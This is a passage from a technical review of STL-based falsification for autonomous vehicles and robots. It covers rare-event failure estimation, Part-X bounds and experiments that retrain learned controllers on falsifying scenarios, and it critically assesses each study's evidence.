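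Splitting was also sensitive to how many runs it discarded. On the rarest rule, discarding too few or too many led to "extinctions", in which all the runs have the same robustness value and the method cannot set a lower threshold. This stops the estimate, whereas a plateau only slows a falsification search.

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a more recent tool that builds splitting into an STL monitor. Quansah and Bonnah report that it estimated a probability of about $2\times10^{-6}$ in 54 levels, which means about 78% of the runs survived each level on average. On a collision-avoidance problem with a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, splitting took 8.3 seconds and plain sampling took 4,200 seconds. But splitting ran on a graphics processor and plain sampling on an ordinary processor, so the 506-fold speed-up can't all be credited to the algorithm.

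Splitting converges to the true probability as the number of runs grows, but it gives no bound on the error for a given number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a finite-sample guarantee.

### How much of the search box fails

Part-X, a relative of Bayesian optimisation, estimates the falsification volume, the share of allowed inputs that violate the requirement. It starts with the whole search box, simulates some inputs, and fits a Gaussian process to their robustness values. If even a pessimistic prediction of the lowest robustness in the box is above zero, Part-X marks the box as satisfying the requirement. If even an optimistic prediction of the highest robustness is below zero, it marks the box as violating the requirement. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and fits a new model to each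 half. It also keeps testing marked boxes and reopens any whose classification becomes doubtful. Because each box has its own model, Part-X can handle a jump in robustness if the cuts fall close to the jump.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the F-16 ground-collision system, varying the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the failing share at 0.0687%, with a 95% interval of 0.0671% to 0.0702%. Uniform sampling gave 0.0679%, with an interval about eight times as wide. From 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a failure, but the Part-X estimate still allowed for a failing share of up to 0.0009%.

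However, the bounds assume that robustness is smooth within each region, that the settings of the Gaussian process are known, and that the first samples produce a model that passes cross-validation. Results on Himmelblau's function, one of Pedrielli and colleagues' test functions, suggest that the intervals can be too narrow. Repeated runs of Part-X gave almost identical estimates of the failing share, at 17.7%, while 150,000 uniform draws gave 17.0%, a difference of more than six standard errors.

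Khandait and colleagues list Part-X's bounds for the competition benchmarks but do not analyse them in depth. The uniform sampling results can be used to check these bounds, because the number of failures found divided by the number of simulations run estimates the same share. In the table, AT52 is the second-gear version of AT51, and CCx requires all four gaps between the five cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds.

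| Requirement | Inputs | Part-X searches that found a failure (of 10) | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Estimate from uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | free | 10 | 9.5% to 18% | 13% |
| AT1 | free | 10 | 0 to 0.07% | below 0.02% |
| AT51 | restricted | 10 | 22% to 59% | 4.9% |
| AT6b | restricted | 10 | 3.4% to 20% | 0.2% |
| AT52 | restricted | 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| CCx | restricted | 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
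| CC4 | restricted | 0 | 0 to 0 | below 0.02% |

The first two rows show how rarity tracks difficulty: Part-X needed about 7 simulations to violate AT2 and 35 to violate AT1.

The other rows give reason for caution. On CCx, the upper bound on the failing share is zero, even though every search found a counterexample. The bound is also zero with free inputs, where nine of ten searches found one. These results contradict the method's assumption that robustness varies smoothly, which implies that inputs close to a counterexample must also fail. On CC4, the bound is zero and Part-X found no counterexample, but ForeSee and CRLFal did. The bounds can also be too high. For AT51 and AT6b, even the lower bound is several times the estimate from uniform sampling.

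The number of dimensions is a likely cause. With restricted inputs, the five-car benchmark has two inputs with 20 segments each, so its search box has 40 dimensions. Cutting each dimension once would create about $10^{12}$ boxes, but Part-X had only 2,000 simulations. A zero from Part-X on such a problem means only that its models predicted no failures. Fifteen thousand uniform draws without a failure are better evidence, since the 0.02% bound they give does not depend on the shape of the robustness function.

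### From the search box to the road

The probability of failure on the road depends on how often the failing conditions occur, so it can differ from the failing share of the search box even when that share is known exactly. The learned detector in the earlier glare example fails whenever glare exceeds 0.70, which is 30% of the range from 0 to 1. If glare that strong occurs in one in 1,000 encounters with a stationary vehicle, the probability of failure per encounter is 0.1%. On a westbound road at sunset, that probability might be 50%. The tester can also change the failing share by widening or narrowing the range, without changing the car.

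Converting the share of scenarios that fail into a failure probability requires a distribution over scenarios. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used a model of standard traffic behaviour to estimate the accident probability of OpenPilot, a commercial driving system. The review *From Research to Practice* (2026) describes a method that learns the distribution from recorded traffic and then applies subset simulation. Practitioners consulted for the review said that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many dimensions remain a key limitation.

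Warner and colleagues model the largest errors that a perception specification would permit, so they don't need to measure real sensor noise. They argue that any sensor within the specification should be at least as safe as the modelled one. But this argument is based only on the size of the errors. Their model draws noise around zero, while a real detector may place a car a metre too far away in frame after frame. Each of these errors would be plausible under the model, but the whole sequence would be extremely unlikely.

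A rare-event estimate is especially sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution because it depends on the tail, where there is the least data. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) offers partial protection. It computes a lower bound on STL robustness that holds with a chosen probability, as long as the real distribution differs from the training distribution by no more than an amount the user must choose.

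A probability per scene also has to be combined with how often the scene occurs. Innes and Ramamoorthy's figure of 0.91% applies to one lane change with fixed starting positions and fixed traffic. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a model of how often hazards arise to estimate the probability of an accident over a given number of operating hours. With a driving-policy failure rate of $10^{-5}$ in hazardous states, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours exceeded 3% in the worst case, and with $10^{-6}$ it stayed well below 1%. Demonstrating the lower failure rate may be very difficult, according to the paper. If that rate means one failure in a million hazardous situations, demonstrating it by plain sampling would take about three million simulations without a failure. At 40 seconds each, they would take nearly four years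 on one machine.

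## Retraining experiments that use falsifying cases

If falsification exposes real weaknesses in a learned controller, training on the scenarios it finds should produce a better controller. Several groups have tried this with reinforcement learning, using a loop of four steps:

1. Train the controller on ordinary scenarios until it can do its task reasonably well.
2. Run a falsifier against the current controller.
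3. Add the scenarios it finds to the training scenarios.
4. Train the controller further, then return to step 2.

Step 1 matters because a poor controller fails almost everywhere. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports that without a good starting controller, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can eliminate them, and training fails.

In this loop, the robustness value guides only the search in step 2, and the controller may learn from a different reward. If the controller improves, the cause may be the extra training or the harder cases rather than the robustness-guided search. A fair control would retrain on the same number of failing scenarios, found by a pass-or-fail search with the same simulation budget. The falsifier should also be run again on the final controllers, since retraining can remove one failure and create another.

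### Braking assistance and adaptive cruise control

The loop goes back to at least 2020, when *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Nair and Althoff, applied it to two neural-network controllers that follow a lead car on a straight road. The requirement was never to hit the lead car or drive backwards. After 200,000 ordinary training steps, S-TaLiRo searched for failures once every ten training rounds and returned ten sets of starting conditions and accelerations for the lead car. The lead car always started at least a safe distance ahead, to keep the scenarios solvable.

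One comparison group of controllers trained only on recorded German motorway traffic, and another trained against an adversary, a second neural network that learned to lower the controller's reward. Wang and colleagues trained ten controllers per method and tested them on 28,037 recorded and 28,037 random scenarios. The table gives the average collision rate.

| Training | Braking assistance, recorded | Braking assistance, random | Cruise control, recorded | Cruise control, random |
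|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Trained adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

The braking result is striking, but the reward is −1 for a collision or for reversing and 0 otherwise, so a car that stops on the motorway and stays there gets the best possible score. The collision rates don't show whether any controller did this. The cruise controller's reward also penalises driving more slowly than the lead car when there is room to speed up. Falsification slightly improved that reward while removing the collisions, so the cruise-control result is better evidence that a controller can become safer while still doing its task.

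Comparison with the adversary partly controls for the effect of harder training cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the adversary's weaker results to its search for low rewards, which need not mean dangerous scenarios. That may be true of cruise control, but in braking assistance the reward drops only when the car crashes or reverses. A more likely problem there is that the adversary gets almost no feedback once the controller rarely crashes, like an optimiser given only Boolean verdicts, while the falsifier still has a distance to minimise.

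This would be an advantage of a graded score, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the adversary and the falsifier use different search algorithms and Wang and colleagues don't report how many failing scenarios each one supplied.

They also chose not to test the controllers on falsified scenarios, because a controller is bound to do badly on those. That is a good reason not to compare average rewards on them, but they could still have measured how many simulations the falsifier needed to find a failure in each final controller.

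### Give-way rules at sea

The maritime study by Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, uses more complicated rules and also reports how often the controller completes its task. A simulated vessel has to reach a goal on the open sea while one other vessel moves nearby. The rules come from the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGs. Müller and colleagues test the three situations in which the controlled vessel must give way: crossing, meeting head-on and overtaking. With times in seconds, the rules have the form

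$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{lasting encounter} \rightarrow (\mathbf{F}_{[60,\,135]}\,\text{turn} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[60,\,210]}\,\neg\,\text{collision course})\big).$$

An encounter counts as lasting once it has continued for 60 seconds. The vessel then has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees and 150 seconds to get off the collision course. Two vessels are on a collision course if, at their present speeds and headings, their 900-metre safety zones would touch within seven minutes.

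A vessel that never meets another vessel satisfies the rule vacuously. Müller and colleagues address this with the separate scores of interface-aware STL. The falsifier first searches for a scenario with a lasting encounter, then minimises the robustness of the response. They also convert all margins to seconds, for example by dividing distances by the top speed, to reduce masking between margins in different units.

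The falsifier steers the other vessel, which must obey the rules itself so that it can't cause a violation by breaking them. In each training round, the falsifier works on 16 scenarios and runs up to 320 simulations for each. The results go into a pool of the latest 1,024 scenarios, which is used to train the controller. The controller's reward includes a fixed penalty for breaking a rule and doesn't depend on the robustness value.

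Müller and colleagues compared three falsifiers: CMA-ES, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best points found so far. They trained the baseline for the same number of steps on random scenarios. They tuned the learning settings for the baseline and reused them for the other controllers, which if anything favours the baseline. They trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

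The ordinary test set contains 10,000 random scenarios, and the falsifying set contains 10,000 from the pools that the falsifiers built during training. The table gives percentages, with the range over the three falsifiers.

| Measure | Ordinary: baseline | Ordinary: falsification | Falsifying: baseline | Falsifying: falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which a give-way rule applied | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 | 66.1 | 47.1–49.8 |
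| Compliance, all scenarios | 95.7 | 96.3–96.6 | 57.6 | 86.7–86.8 |
| Compliance where a rule applied | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |

The baseline's 95.7% compliance rate on ordinary scenarios comes mostly from the 79% of scenarios where no give-way rule applied, which count as compliant automatically. Where a rule did apply, training with falsification raised compliance from 78% to about 90%, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds.

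The vessel's steering affects whether a lasting encounter arises, so this measure compares the baseline and retrained vessels on different sets of encounters, and the baseline's may have been harder. Across all ordinary scenarios, violations fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, a change too small to establish firmly with ten seeds. The comparison would be fairer if every controller started partway through the same encounters.

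The falsification-trained vessels reached their goal much less often than the baseline, in 44% to 47% of ordinary scenarios compared with 75.1%. Müller and colleagues attribute this drop to a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and their example routes show larger evasive turns after falsification. Failing to arrive in more than half of the scenarios is a more serious problem than the delay an operator might accept for better compliance. On the falsifying set, all four methods reached the goal 26% to 31% of the time.

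The gains on the falsifying set are much larger. Memorised scenarios can explain little of this, because the set draws on 30 training runs and only about one scenario in 30 comes from a given controller's own pool. But unlike the baseline, the falsification-trained controllers had practised on this kind of scenario. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* similarly reports that driving policies tended to be safest on scenarios from the generator used to train them.

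The experiment shows that the complete loop changes behaviour, but not that the loop needs a graded search. Even the final falsification-trained controllers broke a rule in about one ordinary scenario in 27, so random sampling with a pass-or-fail check could have supplied plenty of counterexamples, about 12 for every 320 simulations. Those counterexamples might have worked just as well for training, or they might have been too similar to each other. The comparison with the baseline doesn't settle this, because the baseline was trained on all random scenarios, not only the failures, and without the falsifier's extra simulations, up to 5,120 per training round.

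### Robustness as a reward

A simpler idea is to leave out the falsifier and use the robustness value as the controller's reward. Training then raises this value, whereas falsification lowers it.

The simplest danger is that the highest-scoring behaviour may not be the best. If the only rule is to keep a gap of 5 metres, a car gains robustness by dropping further back. If the rule applies only near pedestrians, a car parked away from them satisfies it vacuously. The specification must therefore also require progress, such as reaching a destination by a deadline, and give that requirement enough weight to affect the score.

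Maximising average robustness can also favour a policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy always passes with a robustness of 0.5, while another passes 60% of its runs with a robustness of 3 and fails the rest with a robustness of −1. The second has the higher average, 1.4. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the probability of satisfying the formula instead of expected robustness.

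Robustness also makes learning harder because it depends on the past. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything needed to predict future rewards, but the same position can be worth different amounts depending on what happened earlier. The final robustness value is not yet determined during a run, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) works with an interval that must contain it.

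Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into a reward machine, a small automaton with clocks that tracks which parts of the formula are pending. The controller receives this record along with the state. They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and moving robot arms. The harder specification required a signal to visit two regions in order, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and stay within safe limits. Because the visits are required, the controller cannot satisfy the specification trivially by never leaving the centre.

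The baseline controllers received ordinary robustness as their reward and had either a list of past values or a network with memory. They did much worse on the harder specification than the controller trained with the reward machine, which learned to satisfy it nearly always. A version of the reward machine with only true-or-false transitions satisfied the specifications about as often as the graded version, but usually with smaller margins. In these tasks, a good memory of the formula therefore mattered more than a graded score.

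In a cruise-control experiment, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, used robustness to fine-tune an existing neural network. If $g_k$ is the gap to the lead car in metres at step $k$, the reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \frac{1}{100}\,\min_{0 \le k \le t} g_k .$$

About a tenth of the training episodes started close to the point where even full braking can't prevent a crash. Five training runs of 200,000 steps gave unstable results, and in some the reward fell substantially. Kresse and colleagues tested each controller at ten stages of training, and every version still crashed from some of these difficult starts.

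The formula may explain this. Going from a gap of 1 metre to an overlap of 1 metre lowers the reward by 0.02 per step, the same as going from a gap of 51 metres to one of 49. The reward therefore gives no special weight to a gap of zero, although that is the only value that matters for safety. Because the reward is a running minimum, it also doesn't increase when the controller recovers after its closest approach.

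### Scores for regulators: SAFE-SMART, later ROVER

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025), renamed ROVER in a 2026 revision, uses robustness as feedback for people. A regulator writes safety rules in STL and scores 100 recorded runs of a robot without looking inside its controller. One score is the total robustness of all 100 runs, which ranks controllers just as the average would, and the other is the robustness of the worst run. The developers then use these scores to decide how to change the training.

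Sanano and colleagues used falsifying cases to retrain a learned driver in the video game Mario Kart and a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had learned to reach a target among obstacles. For the game, the developers increased the penalties for speeding and leaving the track and reduced the pressure to finish quickly. For the robot, they added a penalty for jerky turns and increased the penalty for getting close to obstacles. Each table cell gives the result before and after retraining.

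| Rule | Runs that complied (of 100) | Total robustness | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below the speed limit | 30, 83 | −13, 1008 | −12, −10 |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8, 99 | −1740, 80 | −19, −19 |
| Kart: finish a lap in time | 86, 100 | 86, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9, 36 | −1.43, −0.45 | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the target in time | 18, 54 | −39.6, −13.87 | −1.65, −0.88 |
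| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45, 67 | 2.05, 10.09 | −0.23, −0.23 |

Average compliance improved on every rule. The driver still finished every lap in time, so standing still doesn't explain the improvement. However, the worst run hardly changed on four of the six rules.

For two of the kart rules, the robustness values add no information beyond the percentage of successful runs. The lap totals equal the number of successful runs. The track totals fit exactly if every passing run scores 1 and every failing run scores −19. Eight passes and 92 failures then give −1740, and 99 passes and one failure give 80. With only two possible values, the worst score can't improve until every run passes.

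The experiment doesn't test falsification, because nobody searched for failures or added counterexamples to the training. It also doesn't isolate the value of the scores, since the developers could have seen which rules were failing from the percentages alone. The robot's improvement also includes the effect of longer training, because fine-tuning added a few hundred episodes to the original controller's only 500. The extra training may well explain why the robot reached its target in time more often, since neither change to the reward directly encouraged speed.

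Sanano and colleagues scored 100 new runs after retraining but did not search again for failures. A sample of that size would miss a failure that occurs in 1% of runs 37% of the time, and they acknowledge that the method may not suit events that rarely appear in the recorded runs. They also ran the original and retrained robot controllers in a small real enclosure. The original often failed to reach the target, while the retrained one succeeded but turned more often than in simulation.

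### Separating better cases from more cases

Some driving studies, most of which don't use STL, have controls that the falsification studies lack. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* trains each policy on 1,000 scenarios, either from one of several generators of dangerous traffic or from unmodified recordings, so differences between the policies can't be due to the number of scenarios. The policy trained on the paper's own dangerous scenarios completed the most routes in ordinary traffic, so training on harder cases need not make ordinary driving worse.

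Hard cases also have to be solvable. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares training on recorded traffic, on unrestricted attacks, and on solvable attacks, which a good driver could survive. Policies trained on recorded traffic never reached the study's safety target within the allowed training, and those trained on unrestricted attacks took more than 950,000 steps to reach it. Training on randomly chosen solvable attacks gave a crash rate of 14.8% in normal traffic, lower than with unrestricted attacks. Using a method to select among the solvable attacks gave a rate of 11.8%. These results support choosing training cases carefully, but the study did not use robustness to choose them.

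Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned driving planners on their STL-generated attacks, giving the planner a safe response to imitate in each training case. In the most relevant control, they kept the attacks the same and changed only this response, so that the car kept a gap of 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead from shortly after the attack began. The failure rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7% on their dangerous scenarios and from 53.4% to 46.5% on those from a competing generator. The planner also made less progress in the matching scenes without an attack.

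Planners trained on either generator's scenarios showed the same trade-off, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the required gap determines it rather than the generator. A better falsifier can find more situations in which a car drives badly, but the training signal still determines how the car learns to respond and how much of its task it gives up.

### Searching the retrained controller again

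Neither Wang and colleagues nor Müller and colleagues report a fresh falsification search against their final controllers. Both searched repeatedly during training, so with little extra work they could have recorded how the share of searches that found a failure, at a fixed simulation budget, changed over time. A falling share would mean that failures were becoming harder to find. If the share stayed level while compliance on old counterexamples rose, the controller would probably be developing new failures as it fixed old ones.

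Kresse and colleagues warn that retraining changes a policy globally and may introduce new failures. Their alternative, ReachECO, uses a verifier to find dangerous regions and changes the controller's action only there. It repaired all five of their cruise controllers, with a proof that the simulated car can't crash from any of the starting states considered. The method requires known equations for the car's motion and a controller that divides its inputs into finitely many cells, so it can't be used on a camera-based driving system.

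Another of their test cases, a simulated car with a navigation task, shows why runs without failures can't replace a new search or a proof. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not rule out a violation after three time steps. The repair changed 39 cells, including several that the sampled runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these cells contained rare real failures or false alarms from the verifier's approximations.
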